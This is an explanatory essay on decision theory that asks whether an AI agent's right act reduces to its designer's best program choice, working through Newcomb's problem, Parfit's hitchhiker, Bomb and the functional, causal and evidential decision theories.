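# Does what an AI should do reduce to what its designer should have chosen?

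## The question and the terms it needs

A programmed agent is a system whose behaviour follows from a program, or from trained weights (the numbers a neural network acquires in training), that people put in place. Examples include chess engines, self-driving cars, and the AI systems that companies use to trade, bargain and write software. Decision theory studies how an agent should choose. A programmed agent involves two choices, because someone first chooses the program and the agent later chooses what to do. Researchers disagree about whether "What should the agent do?" is a separate question from "Which program should its designer have chosen?"

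### Two negotiating programs

Suppose two companies, A and B, each deploy a negotiating program, and the programs will meet once. Each program can cooperate, by offering fair terms, or defect, by pressing for an unfair advantage. If both cooperate, each company gains $2 million. If both defect, each gains $1 million. If only one defects, its company gains $3 million and the other gains nothing. The table shows these gains in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

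| | B's program cooperates | B's program defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A's program cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A's program defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

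Defecting earns A's company 1 more than cooperating, whatever B's program does. If B's program cooperates, A's company gets 2 from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If B's program defects, A's company gets 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. A therefore doesn't need to guess what B will do or know B's payoffs. The same holds for B, so both programs defect and each company gets 1, although each would have gotten 2 if both had cooperated.

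The game changes if the companies submit their programs in advance and each program reads the other's code before it acts. Company A then chooses a program for B's program to read, rather than choosing directly between cooperating and defecting, and its choice can affect what B's program does, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Suppose B's program cooperates if the code it reads is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A submits the same code, both programs cooperate and A gains 2. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gains at most 1. A therefore does best to copy B's program, and B then has no reason to switch. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the term "program equilibrium" for such a pair, in which neither company gains by changing only its own program.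 Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so open code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

The trouble starts when the programs run. A's program has read B's code and found it identical to its own, and B's program has read A's code and is about to cooperate. If A's program defected now, without any change to the code B's program read, A's company would gain 3 instead of 2, so the old argument for defecting seems to apply again. But to have a program that defects here, the company would have had to submit different code, and it would have ended up with 1. Defecting therefore seems right if we consider only the moment of action, but cooperating seems right if we consider which code to submit.

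### Acts, policies and programs

An act is what the agent does on one occasion, given what it has observed. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A program is code that carries out a policy. In the game where programs can't read each other, there is nothing to observe, so a policy is a single act, leaving chance aside. When programs can read each other, the observation is the other side's code, so a policy must assign an act to every program the agent might face.

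Programs and policies need separate terms because different programs can carry out the same policy. Renaming a variable throughout B's program leaves its policy unchanged, but the original program will defect against the renamed one because their texts no longer match. The designer therefore has to consider the code as well as the behaviour.

Time gives another reason. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define an "agent function", which is what the term policy means here, as a mapping from everything the agent has perceived so far to an action. They then observe that many such functions have no program that computes them fast enough on a given machine. A chess program that searches every line to the end would find the best move, and would lose on time long before finding it. They propose to judge programs by their results. In slightly simplified notation, the value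 of a program *l* is

V(*l*) = Σ p(*E*) × U(the history that *l* produces in *E*),

where *E* ranges over the environments the agent might meet, p(*E*) is the probability of each, and U scores how things turn out. The designer's problem is to find the program with the highest value among those the machine can run. Maximising over policies that no program can deliver would be idle, since "it is over programs that designers have control".

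The designer is whoever chooses the program or the process that produces it. For a hand-written negotiator, the designer chooses the rules. For a trained one, the designer chooses the data and the scoring, and has looser control because training may produce a policy that nobody wrote down or fully intended. In both cases the choice covers far more than one act. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, give the example of a car programmed to brake sharply for pedestrians. The car may meet several pedestrians in its path or none, but the programmer has given it a disposition to brake, which other people can know about beforehand.

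### Expected value, and two ways to work it out

Most decision theories rank acts by expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If B's program cooperates with probability *q* whatever A's program does, then the table's payoffs make cooperating worth 2*q* to company A and defecting worth 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Defecting is therefore worth 1 more for every *q*.

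Deciding which probabilities to use is hard when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probabilities of outcomes given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would cause. In the statistical terms of Sjölander (2026), *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, EDT uses the average result among agents who in fact perform the act, while CDT uses the average result if an outside intervention made everybody perform it.

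The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and which Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, first discussed in print. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The boxes can no longer change. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, about people who take one box and people who take two alike. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works through the figures:

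- For EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. The agent should take one box.
- For CDT, let *p* be the probability that the million is already there. One box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more than that, whatever *p* may be. The agent should take both.

The predictor need not be very accurate for EDT and CDT to disagree. EDT favours taking one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, while CDT favours taking both at any accuracy. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at 60% accuracy, but Neal doubts this.

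The EDT figures hold only if the agent knows nothing else that bears on the prediction. Neal discusses a contestant whom the predictor has asked only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before deciding that the opaque box is empty. Her own choice then gives her no new evidence, and the theories no longer conflict.

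Judged by winnings, EDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem. Another standard example favours CDT. In it, a lesion makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Smokers get cancer more often, so on a plain reading of EDT, an agent who would enjoy smoking should abstain, although abstaining protects nobody. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use the two cases to argue that neither theory is adequate. Fifty-seven years after Nozick's paper, there is still no consensus on Newcomb's problem. Neal concludes in favour of taking both boxes whenever the predictor uses methods that are feasible today.

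Suppose the agent facing the boxes is a program, and the predictor examines it before filling them. An engineer who installs a one-boxing program causes the predictor, nine times in ten, to put in the million. Because the engineer's choice affects what the predictor does, CDT values installing a one-boxer at $900,000 and a two-boxer at $101,000. Yet once the predictor has acted, taking both boxes is the better act according to CDT. CDT therefore recommends building a machine that will act irrationally by CDT's own standard. Causal decision theorists know this and can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* notes that they may call it rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still call taking one box irrational. Conitzer (2019), in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, remarks that under any of these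 theories, whoever designs the algorithm has a strong power of commitment and "might as well use it".

### What "should" means for a machine

When people say that a machine should do something, they may mean that it has a moral duty to do it, that doing it is rational, or merely that it would do it if it were working properly. Much confusion comes from switching between these meanings.

Proper functioning is the least demanding sense of "should". The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson held that a toaster ought to toast bread, meaning that one that doesn't is defective. In this sense, a negotiating program should do what its makers built it to do, and it malfunctions if a bug makes it read an acceptance as a refusal. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends such statements about artifacts against the standard position that norms apply only to human agents.

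Rational choice concerns the fit between means and ends. A negotiator that is instructed to accept the first offer it receives, and always does, functions properly but serves its company badly. Moral duty differs from both proper functioning and rational choice. Francis and Karhu describe an autonomous weapon that receives a properly authorised order to fire on an innocent civilian. The weapon ought to fire by the standard of proper functioning, but a human operator plainly ought not to direct it to. They also deny that present-day machines have any moral duties, which is a separate and disputed claim.

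The phrase "rational given its goals" needs care because a program's goals may differ from its designer's. Russell and Subramanian place the scoring function outside the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. A designer may also give the program other goals on purpose. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, suggests building agents that care what happens to others. If A's negotiator valued the sum of the two companies' gains, then against a cooperator it would value cooperating at 4 and defecting at 3. Against a defector, it would value cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2. Cooperating would then be rational given the program's goals, even when it left company A with nothing. Below, a program's goals are assumed to be its company's payoffs unless stated otherwise.

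### The question, and two directions of reduction

Suppose the goals, the situation, and what the designer knew when choosing are all fixed, and everyone agrees on which program the designer should have chosen. Does that settle what the agent should do when it acts, or is there a further fact about the act that could conflict with the design choice? The question arises for both rational choice and moral duty, and the answers may differ. Asking whether the machine functions properly doesn't settle it, because proper functioning is judged by the purpose the makers actually gave the machine, and they may have chosen badly.

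To answer "yes" is to accept a reduction from act to design, in which what the agent should do is derived from what its designer should have chosen. Some people reason in the opposite direction, from act to design choice. To decide how to program a machine, they ask what an agent in its place ought to do, and then build a machine that does it. This is a reduction from design to act. Its best-known moral version is what Francis and Karhu call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, on which people may program a machine to do exactly what an impartial human may do in the same circumstances.

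The two reductions are easy to confuse because both imply that the answers about act and design always agree. They differ over which answer to revise when the two seem to conflict. In the Newcomb case, someone who reduces act to design starts from the $900,000 that the one-boxing program can expect and concludes that the agent should take one box. Someone who reduces design to act, and who accepts CDT about acts, starts from the claim that taking both boxes is rational and concludes that the engineer should build a two-boxer, at an expected cost of $799,000. One can also reject both reductions and let the answers differ.

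There are three competing views. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of the policy view, which is that an act is right when the best policy prescribes it, even if another act would now do better. Schwarz takes the two-question view, which is that which agent to build and which act is rational are separate questions with separate answers. Francis and Karhu hold the designers-only view about today's machines, which is that the machines have no duties, so only the designer's choice can be right or wrong.

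## The view that the right act is what the best policy prescribes

On the policy view, if a designer should have built an agent to pay its debts, the agent ought to pay them, even when it would be better off keeping the money. Philosophers defended versions of this view for humans well before anyone applied it to software.

### From constrained maximisation to functional decision theory

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves her best on each occasion. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate in return, even when she could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that a rational person would choose to be a constrained maximiser if people can read each other's dispositions well enough. He also held that acting on a rationally chosen disposition is itself rational.

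How well people must read each other depends on the payoffs. In the negotiating game, these are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. With probability *q*, a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator and is exploited. The constrained maximiser then expects 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*, and the straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 2*rq*. Constrained maximisers do better when *p*/*q* is greater than (1 + *r*)/*r*. If half the population is constrained, recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. With *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, constrained maximisers average 1.3 and straightforward ones 1.2.

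Edward McClennen made a similar case for plans within a single life in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even if she reaches a step where she would prefer to abandon it. A "sophisticated" chooser foresees that she would abandon it and settles for a worse plan she will keep to. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou surveys the arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some proponents say that she may rationally decline to reconsider a settled plan. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single actions, and consider it rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences.

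According to Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory", from *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), agents should do what they would have bound themselves to do, even if they never had the chance to bind themselves. Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, calls Meacham's theory the closest academic theory to functional decision theory (FDT), the version of the policy view that Yudkowsky and Soares defend.

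Wei Dai had already proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Dai thought of the agent as a program that several computers might be running and whose behaviour others might work out from its code. FDT grew out of the same discussions. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares present FDT to philosophers and name Gauthier and Meacham among those who had proposed related ideas.

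### The rule

Let P stand for the agent's probabilities before it observes anything, which are known as its prior. The value of a policy π is

EU(π) = Σ P(*o* | π) × U(*o*),

where *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | π) is the prior probability of *o* if the agent follows π, and U(*o*) is how good *o* is by the agent's goals. The agent picks the policy π* with the highest value. When it observes *x*, it performs π*(*x*), the act that π* assigns to *x*. Apart from the limits on what a machine can compute, this is the criterion that Russell and Subramanian give designers for choosing a program. A designer who shared the agent's prior and goals would be solving the same problem, which is why the policy view can read the right act off the right design.

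In most situations the rule agrees with ordinary advice. Suppose the policy makes no difference to what the agent observes, and affects the outcome only through the act the agent performs. The sum then splits into one part for each observation:

EU(π) = Σ P(*x*) × (expected utility of doing π(*x*), given *x*).

The agent can maximise each part separately, which amounts to learning *x*, updating its beliefs and choosing the best act.

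Following a policy chosen in advance doesn't mean ignoring what one has learned. The philosopher William MacAskill overlooked this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) when he objected to judging choices by the prior. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has tasted both and now knows that she prefers hummus. MacAskill thought the prior would still recommend avocado. Abram Demski, a researcher who works on UDT, replied that the best policy by the prior is to choose whichever sandwich one turns out to like.

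The sum no longer splits when someone predicts the agent, because what the agent would do on seeing *x* may affect whether it ever sees *x*. An act that is best given *x* may then belong to a policy that does badly overall.

FDT applies the same idea one observation at a time. On observing *x*, an FDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

Here V is the value of the outcome, and G is a map of what depends on what. The "do" sets the output of the agent's decision function for the input *x*, and changes everything that depends on that output, including other people's predictions of it. A CDT or EDT agent would condition on *x*, but an FDT agent uses *x* only to identify which output to set. An FDT agent holding a blackmail letter can therefore reason that if its function refused to pay, the letter would probably never have come.

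FDT and UDT differ in three ways. First, the later form of UDT chooses a whole policy, while the FDT formula above chooses a single output. Suppose two copies of a program receive the labels 1 and 2 and win a prize only if they press different buttons. The policy "press A if labelled 1, press B if labelled 2" wins, but an agent that considers only its output for label 1 can't settle on A or B without knowing what the copy labelled 2 will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer the whole-policy form but use the simpler one because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

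FDT also needs the map G, which must show how changing one mathematical result would affect others. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing it. Demski points out that UDT needs no such map when a single agent faces a fully specified tree of chance events and choices. The best policy is then the strategy with the highest expected value from the start of the tree, even if it is not the best from every later point. Demski regards FDT as an umbrella term for theories of this kind.

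The theories can also disagree about how much of what it knows the agent should ignore. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a UDT agent pays even after seeing tails. In a variant, a distant digit of pi replaces the coin, with odd counting as heads and even as tails. An agent that has calculated that the digit is even knows that heads was never possible, but a UDT agent still pays if its prior dates from before the calculation. Schmied thinks that FDT, as many people understand it, handles this case worse.

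### Parfit's hitchhiker and the argument from success

The policy view is most attractive in a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. An agent is dying in the desert without any money. A driver offers a lift to the city for $1,000, which the agent could withdraw on arrival. She can't enforce payment, but she can predict with 99% accuracy whether the agent will pay, and she leaves behind anyone she thinks won't. Being left in the desert has a value of 0, and being rescued has a value of 1,000,000.

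| Policy | Driver predicts correctly (99%) | Driver errs (1%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay on arrival | Rescued, pays: 999,000 | Left behind: 0 | 989,010 |
| Refuse on arrival | Left behind: 0 | Rescued, keeps the fare: 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

The driver doesn't need to be nearly this good. Paying is the better policy whenever her accuracy exceeds about 50.03%.

Once the agent reaches the city, though, the rescue has already happened and paying only loses 1,000, so a CDT agent refuses. An EDT agent also refuses, because it already knows it is safe and would learn nothing good from paying. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers went into this desert, about 990 payers and 10 refusers would reach the city. Each refuser who reached it would be 1,000 better off than each payer who did.

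Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the agent should pay, and that the same reasoning covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. They offer three arguments. First, any agent with enough warning would bind itself to pay, so it makes sense to act as if it had. Second, an agent that acts this way never has a reason to avoid information, whereas an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing the transparent boxes. Third, agents who pay get more of what they want. They put the most weight on the third argument and say that it gives the other two their force.

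Blackmail shows how the argument works when predictors make mistakes. A blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent sends $1,000, and makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. An agent that would pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, an agent that would refuse loses $900 on average. Refusing is the better policy, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the threat. If the error rate rises above 0.1%, paying becomes the better policy and the FDT agent pays.

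On the policy view, an act can be good evidence of a good outcome and still be wrong. In a case from Levinstein and Soares, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains in it that he sends it only if exactly one of two things holds: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be good evidence that the house is sound. But a policy of paying doesn't make termites less likely. It only means that she gets the letter when the house is sound, and then loses $1,000. With a policy of refusing, she loses money only if she has termites, so UDT and FDT agents refuse, as CDT agents do.

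In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked the argument from success in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. One complaint is that every theory does best by its own measure. CDT agents do best if we count the gains their acts cause, and EDT agents do best if we count the gains their acts indicate, so counting the gains that flow from the agent's decision procedure assumes what needs proving. Demski had answered a similar complaint from MacAskill. If CDT or EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would by their own standards pick FDT for many of these cases, and an FDT agent would pick FDT too. The measures are therefore not equally good, at least for deciding which procedure to install.

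Critics can accept that and still deny that it bears on the act. According to Bentham's Bulldog, the argument assumes that the dispositions that benefit an agent are also the rational ones. What a CDT agent may do in advance is also disputed. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of the post asked why an agent should be free to bind itself by deciding to follow FDT but not in some other way. If, before meeting the driver, a CDT agent may resolve to pay, and the resolution holds, it gets the lift too. FDT keeps an advantage in dilemmas the agent didn't foresee, because an FDT agent needs no advance resolution.

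Bentham's Bulldog also offers a gruesome variant. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only those he predicts will cut off one of their own legs thirty years after waking, for no benefit. As in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent has already received something very valuable, and the best policy now requires a sacrifice that achieves nothing. Yet far fewer people will feel that they ought to cut. Losing a leg is much worse than paying a fare, but the cases also differ in that nobody rescued the sleeper in the hope of being paid. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves suspect that people feel they should pay the driver partly for moral reasons. If so, the hitchhiker case supports the policy view less than it first seems to, because some of the pull towards paying comes from owing the driver money.

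### Which problems count as fair

No decision theory succeeds everywhere. If a billionaire paid $1,000,000 to everyone who follows CDT, CDT agents would end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim that their theory succeeds only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma. Newcomb's problem qualifies, they say, because the predictor cares only about whether the agent will take one box, not why.

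They admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, so the problem passes the test for fairness, yet an FDT agent is bound to lose while other agents may win. MacAskill thinks an appeal to a class of problems nobody can define is weak support for a theory.

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026), a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the restriction to fair problems by symmetry. In "Newcomb's Revenge", the agent gets the million only if a simulation of it, which believes it is in the ordinary Newcomb problem, takes both boxes. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. In "Newcomb's Apology", the agent gets the million only if the deceived simulation takes one box, and the winnings are reversed. Every problem that penalizes an agent for what it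 would do elsewhere has a counterpart that rewards it for the same behavior. If the two are equally likely, they cancel out, and only the fair problems distinguish the theories.

The argument depends on that equal weighting. If Revenge has probability *a* and Apology has probability *b*, CDT's net advantage from the pair is (*a* − *b*) × $1,000,000. Someone comparing theories in the abstract may see no reason to give either problem more weight, but an engineer building an agent for a known environment may well have one. A commenter on the post also disputed that Newcomb's problem is fair. On another natural definition it is unfair, because the predictor punishes exactly those agents who choose the act with the best effects.

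Schwarz raises a difficulty that involves no hostile predictor. A man deciding whether to have children knows that they would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had prescribed not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable. But somebody designing only the son would do better to make him a CDT agent, since the father has already followed FDT. A defender might answer that the case is like the hitchhiker's, because a family that avoided such misery would have died out a generation earlier. However, FDT evaluates what would follow if the decision function had a different output wherever it runs, and a designer usually controls only one of those places. So even if FDT is right about how to act, it doesn't always prescribe what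 the agent's own designer should have chosen.

### Bomb

MacAskill devised the best-known test of the policy view, a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She erred once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict its behaviour again.

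As stated, the case leaves open what the predictor considered. If she simulated an agent that saw no bomb, the best policy is to take Left when it looks empty and Right when it holds a bomb, and nobody burns. The case is a test only if she predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and Schmied rewrites it to say so. There are then two serious policies:

- Take Right on seeing the bomb. The predictor almost certainly foresees this and plants the bomb, so the policy costs about $100.
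- Take Left even on seeing the bomb. The predictor almost certainly foresees this and leaves Left empty, so the policy costs nothing, apart from a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death.

If the agent values its life at *L* dollars, taking Left has an expected cost of *L*/10²⁴, so it is the better policy as long as *L* is less than $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. At a more ordinary figure of $10 million, the risk costs a tiny fraction of a cent. An agent could avoid this result by treating death as infinitely bad, but then it should also pay any sum for any reduction in risk, however small, which nobody does. At $10 million, Left is the better policy even if the predictor is far less accurate, as long as she errs less than once in 100,000 cases.

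So under UDT and FDT, an agent looking at the bomb should take Left. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. The agent knows that Left means burning and Right means losing $100, so the principle requires Right. CDT and EDT agents take Right and survive.

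Doubting the predictor's reliability does not change what the policy view prescribes. An agent that would take Left but sees a bomb has good reason to think the predictor is less reliable than advertised. Suppose it initially gave a one-in-a-billion chance that she placed bombs by tossing a coin. On seeing the bomb, it should be almost certain that she did. But the policy view compares policies using the probabilities the agent held before seeing the bomb, and on those this doubt adds only about half a cent to the expected cost of taking Left. An agent that follows the policy view would therefore take Left while believing that the predictor was a fraud.

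### How defenders answer Bomb

Demski accepts the verdict but rejects the way MacAskill judges it. Demski argues that anyone who states a decision problem should say how one could reliably put agents into it, and that we should then score agents on the whole procedure. In Bomb, the procedure is to predict what an agent will choose, fill the boxes accordingly and let it choose. Out of 10²⁴ agents disposed to take Left, about one burns and the others save $100 each. Demski compares objecting on behalf of the one who burns to calling a bet irrational because it lost, when the odds in its favour were a trillion trillion to one.

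Demski's demand is reasonable because it exposes problems that can't arise. With a perfect predictor, an agent disposed to take Left would never see the bomb, so the question of what it should do on seeing it wouldn't come up. But the comparison with gambling is only partly right, because a gambler who has lost can't withdraw the bet, while the agent in Bomb still has two boxes in front of it, one of which costs only $100. The comparison is closer if the agent has no real choice because its program already settles what it will do, but whether it has a real choice needs separate treatment.

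Other defenders argue that the agent can't be sure whether it is real or a simulation. If the predictor ran a simulation that saw the bomb, an agent that sees the bomb may be that simulation, and by taking Left it would save the real agent $100. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent would know it is real. A LessWrong commenter answered that a difference the agent can notice may also change its decision, which would make the simulation a poor guide to what the agent will do.

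The appeal also depends on what the agent cares about. One commenter on MacAskill's essay considers an agent that cares only about whoever it happens to be. This agent should take Right, because Left kills it if it is real, and if it is the simulation, it will cease to exist after choosing, whatever it chooses. UDT can't give that answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world and can't represent a preference about which person in them is "me". The commenter considers this a real limitation for humans, who plausibly have such preferences, but sees no reason to build an AI that has them.

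A July 2026 version of Bomb gives the predictor a motive. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, and the company can either pay $100 to recover it or refuse and take a huge loss. Refusals also hurt the extortionist, who wastes effort and attracts police attention, so he predicts what each company will do and attacks only those that will pay. A company that would refuse is safe, except in the one case in 10²⁴ when he misjudges it. Paying is like taking Right, and refusing is like taking Left with the bomb inside. The only new element is that refusals hurt the extortionist. The verdict looks less bizarre in this version because people are used to the idea that a firm refusal deters attacks and occasionally leads to a large loss.

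The ransomware version explains why it is good to be a company that refuses to pay. It is less helpful about what a company should do after the attack, because much of the appeal of refusing in real life is that future attackers might be watching. MacAskill removes that consideration by making the agent the last person alive. Schwarz does the same with a case in which paying a blackmailer $1 would prevent the agent's ruin, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and nothing similar will ever happen again. "Of course you should pay!" he writes. The agent can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an argument, since neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts.

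Schmied tries to end the stalemate by no longer claiming that these acts are rational. Everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself in advance to refuse blackmail, if it can. Schmied proposes one general commitment, to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Somebody who has made this commitment will pay the driver, refuse the blackmailer and take Left, and can admit that each act is irrational at the time. The practical advice is almost exactly the same as FDT's, without the claim that burning to death is the rational choice.

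In the discussion that followed, Dai objected that saying we should force our future selves to be irrational gives up too early on finding an account of rationality under which we could simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that the proposal was mainly a way to get sceptics to consider the smaller claims first, and agreed that it ultimately fails. Schmied told another reader that defenders of FDT and UDT make a stronger claim, that the act which looks irrational on the spot is the correct one. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied argues that this claim makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that those commitments are true.

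## The view that building well and acting well are separate questions

Someone who takes the two-question view can agree with Yudkowsky and Soares in nearly every case about which agent a designer should build. Both can say that an engineer whose machine will face Newcomb's predictor should build it to take only one box. They disagree about whether the machine acts correctly when it passes up the other box's $1,000. On the two-question view, the machine makes a mistake, although the engineer was right to build a machine that would make it.

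### Criteria and procedures

Moral philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. A player wins by checkmate, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian can believe that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, yet make it a rule almost never to lie because she will do more good that way.

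Philosophers usually treat causal decision theory (CDT) as a criterion of rational action, which doesn't by itself tell anyone which program to install. Garfinkel (2019), in *Realism and Rationality*, considers an AI system that can't modify itself and will live in a world full of Newcomb problems. A causal decision theorist wouldn't advise the system's builders to make it always perform the act that CDT endorses, because installing that program is itself an act and would have bad effects.

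Garfinkel also describes a case in which no agent can satisfy CDT at every step. An agent will face a perfect predictor and can first have brain surgery that makes it take one box. CDT favours the surgery because it causes the predictor to put in the million, so refusing it is wrong by CDT. But after the surgery the agent leaves the $1,000 behind, which is also wrong by CDT. Having the surgery is still the best course, even though it leads to an act that CDT condemns.

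Garfinkel thinks FDT's supporters often move between criteria and procedures without noticing. We can measure how well an algorithm performs once we have chosen a measure, but we can't measure the performance of a claim about what makes acts rational. Some definitions of FDT do plainly make it a matter of design. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) defines FDT as taking a computable representation of the environment, searching all possible policy programs and picking the one that ends with the most utility. A causal decision theorist could accept that as an ideal for engineers without changing her mind about what makes acts rational.

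MacAskill proposes global expected utility theory, on which the right thing of any kind, whether an act, a character, a disposition or a set of rules, is the one that maximises expected utility. The theory assesses each directly, and its verdicts on them can differ. In its causal version, the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, at least if the other player would use the money poorly. But the right sort of person to be is a cooperator if the game will recur or if other people can tell what sort of person one is. Rule-consequentialism, by contrast, judges rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. MacAskill reads FDT as an indirect theory of this kind, so he finds it odd to present FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT, which judge acts directly.

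Yudkowsky and Soares argue against separating the question of how to build an agent from the question of how it should act. They say that any parent would be delighted to learn that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT), because FDT agents get more of what they want, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. MacAskill replies that what he would want for a daughter depends on the world she lives in. If people there burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. He also doubts that anyone should use any of these theories to make decisions, since comparing every possible act across every possible state of the world would take years. This second reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on a hostile world. Russell and Subramanian's criterion for choosing programs has the same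 consequence, since the best program for a real machine may be a collection of shortcuts that no decision theory describes.

### Rational irrationality and the paradox of deterrence

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called this pattern "rational irrationality". In one of his examples, an armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children, and so asks him to kill them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best course is to leave before the police arrive. Parfit saw no contradiction in a theory that implies both that taking the drug was rational and that what the man does under its influence is irrational.

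Parfit used another example against Gauthier's claim that it is rational to act on a rationally chosen disposition. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work by threatening to blow them both up with a bomb. The victim could become someone who ignores threats, and others would be able to see that he had. This change would be rational, because threatening him would then be pointless and his servitude would almost certainly end. Suppose, though, that after the change the bomber threatens him anyway, and means it. If Gauthier is right, the victim acts rationally by ignoring the threat and dying. Parfit thought that conclusion plainly false. MacAskill's Bomb, devised decades later, has the same structure.

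Gauthier later narrowed his claim. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that a person should carry out a plan only if she can still expect to do better by it than if she had never adopted it. On this test, the hitchhiker in the desert should pay the driver, because someone never disposed to pay would be dead. But the islander should give in, and the agent in Bomb should take Right. This middle position is attractive because it separates the case where most people side with the policy view from the cases where most don't.

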